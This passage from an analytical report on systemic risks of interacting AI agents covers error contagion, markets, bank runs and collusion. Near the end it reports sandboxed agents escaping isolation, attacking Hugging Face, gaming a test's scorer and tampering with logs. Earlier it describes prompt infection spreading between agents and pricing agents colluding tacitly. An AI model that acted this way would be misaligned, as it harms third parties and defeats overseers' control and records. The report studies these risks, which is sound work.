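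Using different models may help less against persuasion than against technical attacks, because a convincing request may work on many models, while an attack on one program often fails on another. Nagaraj and Lee cite a 2025 trading experiment by Hansen and Lee as evidence that presentation can influence agents. The experiment showed good news in red and bad news in green without changing the stated probabilities, and about a quarter of the agents' decisions became outright errors. No agent was trying to persuade another, so the evidence is only indirect.

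### Experiments on test networks

Agents in a chain can correct errors as well as introduce them, so the effect of a long chain depends heavily on how often they correct what they receive. Suppose each agent turns a correct message into a wrong one 5% of the time. If no agent corrects errors, 40% of messages are wrong after ten agents. If each agent also corrects a fifth of the wrong messages it receives, only 19% are wrong after ten agents, and the share never exceeds 20%, however long the chain.

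In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) report that later agents in a chain corrected some of the unsupported claims made by earlier ones. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten subjects, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, and each agent saw all the earlier answers. In the three-agent chains, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last, on a scale from 0 to 1, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

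The improvement may have little to do with agents correcting one another. GPT-5.3's average score is identical to the average for first answers, and Llama 3's is identical to the average for third answers. This implies that GPT-5.3 always went first and Llama 3 always went third, so Llama 3 may just have made fewer unsupported claims than GPT-5.3.

Agents corrected an error much less when researchers had planted it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tested six popular software frameworks for building teams of agents. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source into the first agent's instructions, then counted how many agents relied on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually relied on it, even in some teams where an agent was assigned to review the work.

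The arrangement of the agents affected how the error spread. In chains, it moved from one agent to the next. In star-shaped teams, where one agent directs the others, it spread suddenly once the central agent had adopted it. In meshes, where agents broadcast to one another, it reached nearly everyone within three steps. In the two star-shaped teams, the starting point mattered even more. An error that started at the centre reached all the agents, while one that started with a worker reached an average of 9.7% of them in one framework and 15.9% in the other.

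Xie and colleagues also fitted a model in which agents can drop an error after adopting it. In each round, an affected agent passes the error to a neighbour with probability β and drops it with probability δ. The error initially grows if βλ > δ, where λ measures how densely the agents are linked (the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records who receives messages from whom). The estimates of δ never exceeded 2.5%, so agents almost never dropped the error.

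In the mesh, β was 37%, so an agent that receives the error from one affected neighbour in three successive rounds has about a 75% chance of adopting it. The simple kp rule gives each link only one chance to transmit a fault, so it can understate the risk when agents exchange messages repeatedly. However, models are trained to follow their instructions, so an error in those instructions probably spreads more easily than an ordinary mistake.

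*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found much weaker contagion. It tested teams of agents, using three Qwen models and six ways of organising the team, on questions that required combining facts from several documents. Factual errors in the input that the agents shared lowered average accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. Errors in one agent's input, which had to spread to affect the others, lowered it by only about 2 to 4 points.

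Xie and colleagues counted the agents that relied on the error, while Yu and colleagues checked whether the team's final answer was right. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the other agents also still had the correct input, so they could still reach the right answer. Faults probably spread most easily where agents cannot check what they receive, as when a payment agent has no access to the shop's warehouse.

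Yu and colleagues also tried to predict how strongly each team would react to an error. They measured how much each agent's output changed when its input changed, then combined these measurements based on which agents sent messages to which. Their predicted ranking of the teams and test conditions correlated with the actual ranking at 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored the intermediate steps. Their predictions of the size of each reaction were less reliable.

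This qualifies the argument that testing agents individually reveals little about what they do together. An operator that knows how agents respond to errors and how they are connected can predict some of the contagion. But Yu and colleagues worked with fixed teams whose connections they knew. In an open market, where a purchasing agent might contact any shop, it may be that nobody knows how the agents are connected.

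Malicious instructions can spread much as errors do. Bisconti and colleagues use the term *prompt infection* for cases where one agent's output includes an instruction that the next agent accepts and passes on. Once this happens, a filter on a single agent no longer contains the problem.

Xie and colleagues tested deliberate attacks by introducing false claims into teams of agents from outside. A plainly worded claim usually failed to reach the team's final result. A more convincing version reached it in at least three-quarters of runs on five frameworks, and in about a third to a half of runs on the sixth. This is more direct evidence than the trading experiment that presentation can affect how far an attack spreads. They also developed a defence that checks claims as they pass between agents, without changing which agents can communicate. It kept the false claim out of the final result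 in at least 89% of runs.

### Networks of deployed agents

All these experiments used networks that researchers had built for testing, and Nagaraj and Lee's outbreaks were computer simulations. The best measurements of a live network come from Moltbook, a social platform on which only AI agents post. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) analysed its first three and a half days, when 6,159 agents wrote 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments. A small number of agents produced much of the activity. The shortest path between two agents averaged 2.91 links, so a fault could in principle cross the network in a few steps.

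*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports an average of 4.16 connections per agent, and its other figures imply a sample of about 380 agents. If the links were random, a fault would need at least a 24% chance of crossing each link to spread widely. The real threshold could be much lower because the links are unevenly distributed. According to *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026), a few agents started exceptionally many interactions, and well-connected agents tended to interact with less connected ones. That pattern is closer to the star-shaped teams, where an error at the centre reached everyone.

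An operator who protected a few central agents to limit the spread of faults would have to keep identifying new ones. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), which covers more than 1.8 million comments up to 8 February 2026, found no agents that remained dominant over time.

Moltbook also differs from a market in that its links are comments and replies, and an agent can reply to a post without believing it or acting on it. The measurements therefore give some information about k but very little about p, the probability that a fault passes along a link. There appears to be no measurement of p among deployed agents, either on Moltbook or in networks where agents place orders and make payments.

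## Speed: agents that react to one another faster than people can intervene

The formulas for contagion estimate how many agents a fault reaches, but not how long it takes to spread. Time matters because AI agents can react to one another within seconds, while people may need minutes or hours to notice a failure and decide what to do.

### How a selling spiral grows

The ten funds that all had to sell when their bond lost value were in a feedback loop. Suppose every 1% fall in a price triggers sales that push it down by a further g%. An initial fall of 1% then leads to another of g%, then g²%, and so on. The total fall, in percent, is

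1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g)

This is 2% if g is 0.5, 10% if g is 0.9 and 20% if g is 0.95. Once g reaches 1, each round of selling lowers the price at least as much as the last, and the rule gives no limit. In the ten funds' case, a 2% fall forced sales of £180 million. In the first round, g would be 0.5 if those sales lowered the price by 1%, and 0.9 if they lowered it by 1.8%.

With g at 0.9, the formula gives a price fall of about 6.5% over the first ten rounds, whether a round takes a day or a second. But ten daily rounds give other investors two working weeks to notice that the bond is cheap and buy it, while ten one-second rounds give them only ten seconds, so only other machines can respond. Fast selling can therefore raise g, because slower buyers who would have supported the price do not have time to act.

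### What a ten-minute delay costs

Suppose a disturbance, such as the number of mistaken orders that agents place, doubles every 30 seconds. If a team takes ten minutes to stop it, it doubles 20 times and grows about a millionfold. Stopping it in five minutes would limit the growth to about a thousandfold, and an automatic check that stops it after one minute would limit the growth to fourfold. In general, the disturbance grows by a factor of 2^(T/d), where T is the response time and d is the doubling time.

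Real disturbances can't grow forever. If the mistaken orders start with one of 1,000 agents, every agent is affected after about ten doublings, and the growth stops. Agents also run out of money or things to sell. The ten funds had to sell £90 million of bonds for each 1% fall in the first round, but would have to sell only £72 million in the second, because they held fewer. Spending limits and buyers looking for bargains can slow the growth sooner.

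These limits are reassuring only if they take effect before most of the system is affected. With 1,000 agents, the doubling stops after about five minutes because every agent has been affected, so a team that responds after ten minutes is too late.

Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England thinks that having a person approve every action is unlikely to be realistic, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026). Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, argue that people cannot effectively supervise AI at machine speed, and that competition rewards firms that remove people from decisions.

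### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-known example of fast feedback between automated traders is the "flash crash" in American markets on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index fell by nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered most of the loss. Regulators most closely examined trading in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reports that about 250 firms traded it between 2pm and 3pm that day.

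Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American regulators of shares and futures, investigated the crash and released their findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). They concluded that the crash began with an investor who wanted to protect itself against a fall in the value of its shares. The investor set out to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth $4.1 billion according to the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

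WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the investor left the sale to a program. Each minute, the program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts the market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. It completed the sale within 20 minutes.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and hold little for long, bought many of the first contracts and soon tried to sell them. Few other buyers remained, so these traders sold contracts rapidly to one another. In about 15 seconds, starting at 2:45:13pm, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, while the price fell by 1.7%.

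All this trading also sped up the selling program, which set its pace by volume. If traders raise a minute's volume from 50,000 to 100,000 contracts by passing contracts back and forth, a program that targets 9% of volume sells 9,000 in the next minute instead of 4,500, even though no new buyer has arrived.

At 2.45pm and 28 seconds, the exchange's automatic safeguard paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price stabilised, then recovered. FOW reports that one firm sold without buying between 2.32pm and 2.51pm, so the recovery began while a large seller was still active. That firm's selling alone therefore cannot explain the fall, which also depended on how few buyers were left.

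The trouble in individual shares continued for a time after the pause. Finextra's *Flash in the pan?* describes how major traders withdrew and how the resulting lack of liquidity (the ease with which people can trade without moving the price much) led some securities to trade at absurd prices. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, made at prices at least 60% away from those of moments earlier.

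Researchers and regulators have since disputed the causes. In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko and colleagues compared trading records from that day with those from the previous three days. They found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. This suggests that these traders did not start the crash, but it also means that their usual trading did nothing to stop it.

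In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from home in London, with spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. They alleged that his large sell orders had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but his share of the blame for the crash remains unclear because he had switched off his program a few minutes before the steepest part of the fall.

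The 2010 crash is evidence about much simpler systems than today's AI agents. The programs followed narrow rules and could not read a news report or negotiate. Agents that run on language models also usually take seconds to reach a decision, so a spiral among them would probably develop more slowly than the 15-second spiral in that crash. It could still finish before people had agreed on what to do.

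### Bank runs within minutes

In a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, applied a similar argument to bank deposits. Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026) summarises the speech. Until now, customers have had to order each transfer themselves. An agent could notice a better interest rate elsewhere, or signs that a bank was unstable, and move the money immediately. If many customers used similar agents, a run could unfold in minutes, before the bank could manage its cash or regulators could step in. Barr stressed that he was giving his own views.

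Suppose a bank has £10 billion of deposits and £2 billion in cash, and can raise another £500 million an hour by borrowing or selling bonds. If customers withdraw £3 billion evenly over eight hours, the bank can pay them all. If their AI agents withdraw the same £3 billion in five minutes, the bank runs out of cash, even if its assets are worth more than its debts.

People can empty a bank quickly without agents. On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion, and they were due to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, when regulators closed the bank. The two sums made up most of its deposits.

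The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee reached a similar view to Barr's in November 2026. According to Business Quarter, it concluded that widespread use of autonomous systems could make deposits and investments move faster, leaving institutions and regulators less time to respond. The committee considers the use of such systems in systemically important functions limited so far.

Agents could also make deposits less stable in calm periods. Most people rarely compare interest rates, which is part of why banks can fund long-term loans with deposits that customers may withdraw at any time. Agents that compare rates every hour would weaken this source of stability. Deposit insurance gives customers less reason to leave a failing bank, but it doesn't discourage them from moving their money to get a better rate.

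Access to accounts is one obstacle to a run driven by agents. Barr said major banks had found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without verifiable authorisation, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). Business Quarter reports that some financial institutions restrict automated access by third parties. Barr called for strict authentication, explicit consent to each action and technical limits on what agents can do. These measures mainly address fraud, but requiring a person to approve each transfer would also slow a run.

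Barr also sees a risk that traders who use similar models will act alike. He had already warned of such herding in February 2025, according to Treasury & Risk (2025). But he said in Milan that generative AI, which includes language models, was not yet widely used for autonomous trading, EconoTimes reports. Gong expects AI agents in finance to remain under human supervision in the near term.

CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that 87% of the contacts in a Federal Reserve survey named AI as a salient risk to the financial system. That figure is weak evidence about fast agents, because the worries it covers include cyberattacks, complex financing and a fall in share prices if AI companies' earnings slow.

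### Why AI could calm small shocks and worsen large ones

Danielsson and Uthemann use game theory to argue that the same AI systems can stabilise markets after some shocks and destabilise them after others. In their model, investors hear bad news and either run, by selling or withdrawing their money, or stay. A crisis occurs if the share of investors who run reaches θ, which measures the system's resilience. Running has a payoff of zero. Staying always costs c, but brings in b only if there is no crisis.

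Now consider an investor who cannot decide. In the model, this investor regards every possible share of runners, from none to all, as equally likely. The chance that the share stays below θ is then θ itself, so staying pays bθ − c on average. This is zero when

θ* = c/b

If c/b is 0.4, for example, a crisis occurs whenever resilience is below 0.4.

AI enters the model in three ways, and the first is better information. More precise estimates of resilience (θ) do not change θ*, but they make investors act together. The table compares investors whose estimates of θ may be off by up to 0.2 in either direction with investors whose estimates may be off by only up to 0.02. In both cases, all errors within the range are equally likely.

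| Resilience after the shock | Share who run, rough estimates | Share who run, precise estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 (small shock) | 28% | 0% |
| 0.35 (large shock) | 53% | 100% |

Precise information stops the needless selling after the small shock. After the large shock, a crisis occurs whether or not the information is precise, but everyone runs when it is.

Second, if AI systems rely on the same data, each investor's system can predict that the others have received the same bad news. When this shared information is precise enough compared with private information, investors may stay or run simply because they expect the others to do the same. A small amount of coordinated misinformation could then cause everyone to run.

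Speed is the third. Danielsson and Uthemann assume that people who try to run get out in time with probability p, whereas AI investors always do. If μ is the share of investors that are AI, the threshold becomes

θ* = (c/b)[(1 − μ)p + μ]

The expression in square brackets is the largest share of investors who can get out in time. With c/b at 0.4 and p at 0.5, the threshold is 0.2 if all the investors are human, 0.3 if half are AI and 0.4 if all are AI. A system with a resilience of 0.25 would therefore survive if all its investors were human, but not if half were AI.

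The model is purely theoretical and gives AI a speed advantage only in exiting investments. No investor in it can buy quickly when prices fall too far, although such buyers could stop a spiral driven by fast sellers. The model therefore shows how speed can make a system more fragile, but not whether faster trading does so on balance.

Danielsson and Uthemann also doubt that AI's information advantage will last in a real crisis. Crises differ in their details, and nobody can predict from past data how politicians and regulators will respond next time. Firms may come to trust AI because it does routine work well, then give it decisions it was poorly trained to make. In the worst case, agents could calm markets in normal times and then all run on a bank that would otherwise have survived.

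### Do language-model traders follow the herd?

In experiments so far, language models have been less prone to herding and bubbles than people. A 2025 study by Hansen and Lee tested for herding by repeating a well-known laboratory experiment with language models in place of people. Participants trade one after another, and each has a private clue about what an asset is worth and can see the earlier trades. Herding means following those trades against one's own clue.

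An example shows why this is often a mistake. Suppose the asset is worth either 0 or 100, and each clue is right 70% of the time. After two traders whose clues point to 100 have bought, a fair price is about 84. If a third trader's clue points to 0, it cancels out one of the earlier clues, so the trader should value the asset at only 70 and sell. But if the price had risen only to 60, the third trader would do better to buy.

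Hansen and Lee found that the AI agents relied mainly on their own clues and made more rational decisions than the human participants in the original experiment. But when explicitly told to maximise profit, the agents could also be led to herd when herding was profitable. The results suggest that AI advice could reduce bubbles caused by people copying one another, but they do not suggest that agents would stay when leaving was more profitable.

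In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), Henning, Ojha and colleagues tested AI traders in another laboratory market, where people tend to create bubbles and crashes. Traders buy and sell an asset whose underlying value they can work out. For example, an asset that pays an average of 70p per period is worth £14 if cash earns 5%. Some markets used one model for all the traders, and others mixed several. Prices generally stayed near the underlying value, and the models showed only a weak tendency to form bubbles.

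The models' strategies also varied less than people's, so fewer traders would take the other side if the shared strategy was wrong.

However, steady prices are not guaranteed. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), Lopez-Lira simulated a stock market and told agents to trade as, for example, value investors, who look for cheap shares, or momentum traders, who follow price trends. The agents consistently followed their instructions, and the markets could produce bubbles. Lopez-Lira also warns that similar prompts could lead to correlated behaviour. An agent told to sell whenever prices fall will help push them down further, even if its model behaves rationally in other experiments.

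In all three studies, agents traded in turns or rounds, so none could gain by exiting a second before the others. The studies therefore tested whether agents copy one another and price assets sensibly, but not whether they race to exit first, as depositors do in a bank run. Business Quarter reports that the Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements are now studying AI agents as portfolio managers in simulated markets, in a collaboration called Project Logos.

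## Agents that learn to coordinate

A shop that cuts its price attracts extra customers only until its rivals follow. The faster they follow, the less the shop gains. AI agents that learn this from experience may stop cutting prices and begin to collude tacitly, like the five pricing agents in the opening example. Agents can also fail in the opposite way, by competing for a resource they ought to share until none is left.

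### Why price cuts stop paying

Most experiments on pricing agents use some version of the same market. Two firms sell similar products that cost $1 each to make. In every round, both firms set a price, and each of 100 potential customers buys one product or neither. If each firm cares only about the current round, both charge about $1.47, which is the competitive price. It is above cost because some customers prefer one product and will pay a little extra for it. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge $1.93.

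At $1.93, each firm earns $33.75 per round. If one firm cuts its price to $1.66, it takes customers from the other and earns about $41, a gain of about $7. If the other firm retaliates and both charge the competitive price in the next round, each earns $22.29, about $11 less than before the cut. One round of retaliation therefore costs the first firm more than it gained from the cut, unless it values a dollar of profit next round at less than about 65 cents this round. After the retaliation, both firms earn more by going back to $1.93.

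A program can discover this pattern by trial and error, because its own records show that low profits follow price cuts. Economists measure how far it gets with the *profit-gain index*:

Δ = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The table applies the index to this market, using the standard demand formula from the experiments.

| Price both firms charge | Profit per firm | Δ |
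|---|---|---|
| $1.47 (competitive) | $22.29 | 0% |
| $1.70 | $30.42 | 71% |
| $1.93 (monopoly) | $33.75 | 100% |
| $2.31 | $24.01 | 15% |
| $2.50 | $15.98 | −55% |

The index measures how much sellers gain, which is not the same as how much buyers lose. Firms that raise the price only halfway to the monopoly level collect 71% of the extra profit. If they raise it above the monopoly level, they lose so many customers that the index falls, and it can turn negative even though buyers pay more than a cartel would charge.

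### Programs that learn by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello started the modern debate with *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They let pairs of *Q-learning* programs set prices in this market. A Q-learning program keeps a score for every price it could charge, with separate scores for each combination of prices the two firms charged in the previous round. It usually picks the price with the highest score but sometimes tries another at random, then adjusts the chosen price's score based on the profit.

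The programs could not communicate, and nobody had told them to collude. In the main two-firm example, Δ averaged about 85%, which corresponds to a profit of about $32 per firm in the table above. To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its price too, and over the next few rounds both prices rose to roughly their earlier levels. The effect was weaker in larger markets, with Δ at 64% for three firms and 56% for four.

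The programs needed several hundred thousand rounds to learn this. A shop that changed its prices every ten minutes would take more than nine years to complete 500,000 rounds, and its costs and rivals would change in that time.

The result also depends on how the programs learn. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) found that Q-learning programs priced much more competitively if, after each round, they worked out what every price would have earned and updated all the scores, instead of updating only the score of the price they had charged. Some of the high prices in such experiments may therefore come from programs that never properly tested the alternatives.

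Some evidence comes from real markets, though it concerns older pricing software. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, where such software became available in about 2017. In places with two or three competing stations, profit margins rose only if all of them adopted it, as one would expect if the programs had learned not to undercut one another. But the researchers could not see the software at work and had to infer which stations used it from sudden changes in their pricing.

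### Language models that set prices

Q-learning programs need long training and may be easy for competitors to exploit. Language models avoid much of that training because they already have general knowledge and can set prices from written instructions. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer started from this difference in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024; later papers cite a 2026 version), which asked whether models without these weaknesses would still collude.

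In the experiment, agents running on GPT-4 set prices in the two-firm market for 300 rounds at a time. In each round, an agent saw its instructions, past prices and sales, and the notes it had written to itself. The instructions told it to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Prices and profits rose above the competitive level in far fewer rounds than with Q-learning.

Fish and colleagues tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. One version reminded agents that a firm that undercuts its competitor usually sells more. Agents with this reminder charged less than the others, but still more than the competitive price. A deployer could therefore cause or weaken collusion with a sentence that looks harmless. In their notes, the agents often wrote about wanting to avoid price wars, which suggests a reason for the high prices.

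Agents can also collude without matching prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models decided how much of several products to supply and divided the market between them. If one shop's agent stocks only washing machines and another's stocks only fridges, each can charge more. A regulator couldn't compare their prices for the same appliance, because the shops would have no appliance in common.

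*Sticky Collusion* (2026) reports a small test of a newer model, GPT-6-Luna, with mixed results. Five pairs of agents played Fish and colleagues' game for 30 rounds. The paper counts a market as collusive once both firms have twice priced between the halfway point ($1.70) and 20% above the monopoly price. Three of the five markets met this test, after 13, 21 and 23 rounds. Prices in the other two stayed above the monopoly level, so those markets were not competitive either. At the top of the range, Δ is only about 15%, so some of this pricing could be poor judgement by the sellers rather than successful collusion, though buyers would overpay in both cases.

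The researchers then continued the three collusive markets for ten more rounds each. When both agents stayed, prices remained in the range in all 30 rounds. When a new agent replaced one of them, prices were in the range in only 9 of 30 rounds, and when new agents replaced both, in 1 of 30. Prices rose because the new agents opened near the highest price mentioned in the instructions, which was above the monopoly price. These were pilot experiments with very few markets, but they cast doubt on the idea that a new competitor will always bring prices down. A newcomer that runs on a similar model and has similar instructions may charge even more.

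### How easily collusion breaks

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) makes the most detailed case against these fears. It first confirms the basic result. Agents told to value future profits highly pushed prices above the competitive level, while agents told to care only about present profits set competitive prices, as expected if the threat of retaliation keeps prices high. The paper then tests a less idealized market.

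| Patient agents in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 36% |
| 4 | 11% |
| 5 | 3% |

Part of the rise from two agents to three may only reflect a lower competitive price, since three firms normally compete harder than two. With five agents, the effect almost disappears. This is reassuring for markets with many sellers, but less so for those with few, such as the cloud market or a town with two petrol stations.

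Some differences between the two agents also weakened collusion. The price increase shrank from 22% to 10% when one agent was less patient than the other, and to 7% when one had less data. A difference in model size did not have this effect, because the smaller model tended to follow the larger one, which kept prices high. This matters for the earlier question of whether firms should use different models, because two models can differ in accuracy or size and still coordinate well.

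The paper also paired language models with Q-learning programs, and prices stayed near the competitive level for 1,000 rounds. It attributes this to the Q-learning programs' inability to interpret the language models' attempts to cooperate. However, Q-learning needed hundreds of times as many rounds in Calvano and colleagues' experiments, so the test shows that the two kinds of program do not collude quickly, but not whether they would collude later.

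Another, less discussed difference from real markets is that these experiments replace customers with a formula that turns prices into sales. A household's purchasing agent could wait a week, look for a second-hand alternative or ask a shop for a private discount. Secret discounts make cartels hard to hold together because a firm cannot retaliate against a price cut it does not see. But if purchasing agents publish or share every offer they receive, sellers could spot price cuts more easily.

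Tacit collusion among shops makes buyers pay more but does not stop a system from working, so it is not a systemic risk as this report uses the term. Collusion is closer to a systemic risk in financial markets, where people rely on the information that prices carry and someone has to be ready to trade.

### Trading agents

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether trading programs can learn the same restraint. Their simulated market contains a few speculators who have some information about an asset's value. Other investors trade for unrelated reasons, which makes prices noisy. When a speculator trades heavily, the price moves towards the asset's true value and all the speculators lose some of their advantage. They would therefore earn more as a group if each traded less. Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop,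 describes the market as a generalised, endlessly repeated version of Kyle's 1985 model.

Dou and colleagues had Q-learning programs make the speculators' decisions. Without any agreement or communication, the programs earned more than they would have under competition, and they did so in two quite different ways.

The first resembles a price war. The programs trade cautiously, and if the price moves more than cautious trading would explain, they treat it as a sign that a rival has traded too much and trade heavily for a while. This works only if the market is quiet enough for a program to tell a rival's trade from noise.

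The second way, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity", involves no threat. Suppose a large order earns $60 or loses $40 with equal probability, for an average gain of $10, while a small order always earns $8. A program that loses $40 on a large order gives large orders a low score and stops placing them, so it never learns that they earn more on average. A program that wins $60 keeps placing large orders, which gives it more chances to correct its score. Bad luck therefore causes lasting mistakes more often than good luck does. If all the programs learn this way, they all trade too cautiously and jointly earn the profits of a cartel. This mechanism still works in noisy markets, where the first one fails.

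In both cases, prices reveal less about what assets are worth, and other investors may find it harder to trade without moving the price. These results come from simple programs in a simulated market. Language-model agents start with more knowledge of markets, so they may be less prone to the second mechanism. By July 2025, the *American Economic Review* had asked for a revised version of the paper, according to Dou's web page.

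Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion". He argues that it means a secret agreement, and that the Wharton paper's abstract rules out agreement, communication and intent. This is a fair point about the second mechanism, where each program makes a mistake. But it matters more for deciding whether anyone broke the law than for financial stability, because uninformative prices hurt the investors who rely on them just as much when nobody intended the result.

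In his May 2024 speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee discussed two ways in which firms' AI models could endanger financial stability. According to a summary by Regulation Tomorrow (2024), he said that deep-learning models are complex and unpredictable, and that a program whose only goal is profit could collude or destabilise the market. In a November 2026 speech, he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026).

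An agent that pursues profit could destabilize a market. Suppose it holds contracts that pay out if share prices swing sharply. If it can cause a swing by selling quickly into a thin market, it can profit overall even if the sales themselves lose money. The agent could learn to do this from which trades were followed by high profits, without any plan to harm the market. Dealers who expect to lose money to such agents may offer worse prices or withdraw.

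Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve made much the same argument a few days later. CNA reports that he named collusion and manipulation among the risks of AI in financial markets and said self-learning algorithms could destabilise those markets. Dou and colleagues' simulations support the concerns about collusion and liquidity more directly than the one about volatility, because the simulated speculators trade less than they would under competition.

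### When agents ought to cooperate and don't

The clearest experiments on the opposite failure, in which agents fail to cooperate, use GovSim, a set of three simulations introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). In one simulation, five agents fish in a shared lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent decides how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. In another, the agents are shepherds who decide how many sheep to graze on a shared pasture. In the third, they own factories and must balance production against pollution.

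If each agent catches 10 tons, 50 remain and the lake is full again the next month, so they can keep fishing indefinitely. If each takes 12 instead, the stock falls to 80 tons in the second month and 40 in the third, which is too little for everyone to take 12. If they share what remains equally, each has caught 32 tons in three months instead of 30, and the lake is empty. Every extra ton an agent catches removes two tons from the next month's stock, but the agent bears only part of that loss. This is an externality, like the higher price the neighbour pays for a washing machine.

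Most models in the original experiments emptied the lake or ruined the pasture. Even the best model kept the resource from collapsing in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents did worse when they could not talk to one another, and the researchers attributed many failures to agents not working out how their choices would affect the group in the long term.

The agents did considerably better with an extra instruction saying that the resource would shrink the next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. The researchers call this *universalisation*, after the moral idea of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. But the instruction also gives the agents the sustainable amount, which they would otherwise have to calculate, so the improvement may come as much from sparing them that calculation as from moral reasoning.

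*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) repeated the main experiments and added newer models, including DeepSeek-V3. Large models could manage the resource with or without the extra instruction, while smaller ones failed without it. In groups that mixed models, the better ones could lead the weaker ones to behave more sustainably.

Newer models do not always cooperate more. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) tested models in a game where players choose how much to pay into a fund that benefits everyone. OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before they answer, cooperated less than some older models. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much more capable ones.

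An agent that thinks ahead and anticipates how others will respond is better at preserving fish in the fishery experiments and at keeping prices high in the pricing experiments. Training agents to cooperate is therefore not a safe general remedy, because their cooperation may benefit some people and harm others.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its agents. Each ran in its own *sandbox*, a closed computing environment meant to isolate it from the other agents and the outside world. The agents found a way to communicate with each other, and many of them took part in a real attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

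Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days investigating at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

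Within four hours, the agents had found a trick that worked on every task in the test, according to Greenblatt's summary (2026). They then spent days working together on ways to make the scoring program accept it, and some tried to tamper with logs. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

The incident is strong evidence that large numbers of agents can divide up work and pursue a joint project that no person planned. The coordination went well beyond that in the pricing experiments, where two agents only learned not to undercut each other. But cooperation was unusually easy in this case. All the agents came from one developer and were taking the same test, so a trick that one agent found was useful to the rest, and the finder lost nothing by sharing it. Two shops' pricing agents compete for customers, and only the threat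 of retaliation keeps them from undercutting each other. The attack is therefore weak evidence about whether agents that work for rival firms would coordinate in the same way.

The OpenAI case illustrates the limits of keeping agents apart. The calculations in the section on contagion assumed that an operator who divides its agents into separate groups knows which of them can reach one another. OpenAI had put each agent in its own group, but about 1,200 of them ended up in a single network.

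## Opacity and replication: counting and tracing agents

Investigators could work out what OpenAI's 1,200 agents had done to Hugging Face because the agents all belonged to OpenAI, which could provide their messages. When AI agents make purchases and payments on behalf of different owners, the records are spread across many companies, and nobody holds all of them. If a thousand sell orders reach a market in the same minute, a supervisor may be unable to tell whether they reflect a thousand decisions or one decision copied a thousand times.

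### What a payment record leaves out

Suppose the washing-machine order goes wrong and a supervisor wants to know whether other orders will too. The table compares what the supervisor would need to find out with what is typically recorded for an ordinary card payment and for a share trade reported under EU rules. Since 2018, those rules have required investment firms to identify the person or algorithm behind a trade.

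| Question | Card payment | EU share-trade report |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | Card number only | A national identifier for a person, or the firm's own code for an algorithm |
| For whom? | The cardholder | The client, or the firm itself |
| On what authority? | Whether the card passed its security checks | Whether someone else decided for the client, but not what the client wanted |
| On which model version? | Nothing | Nothing about the foundation model |
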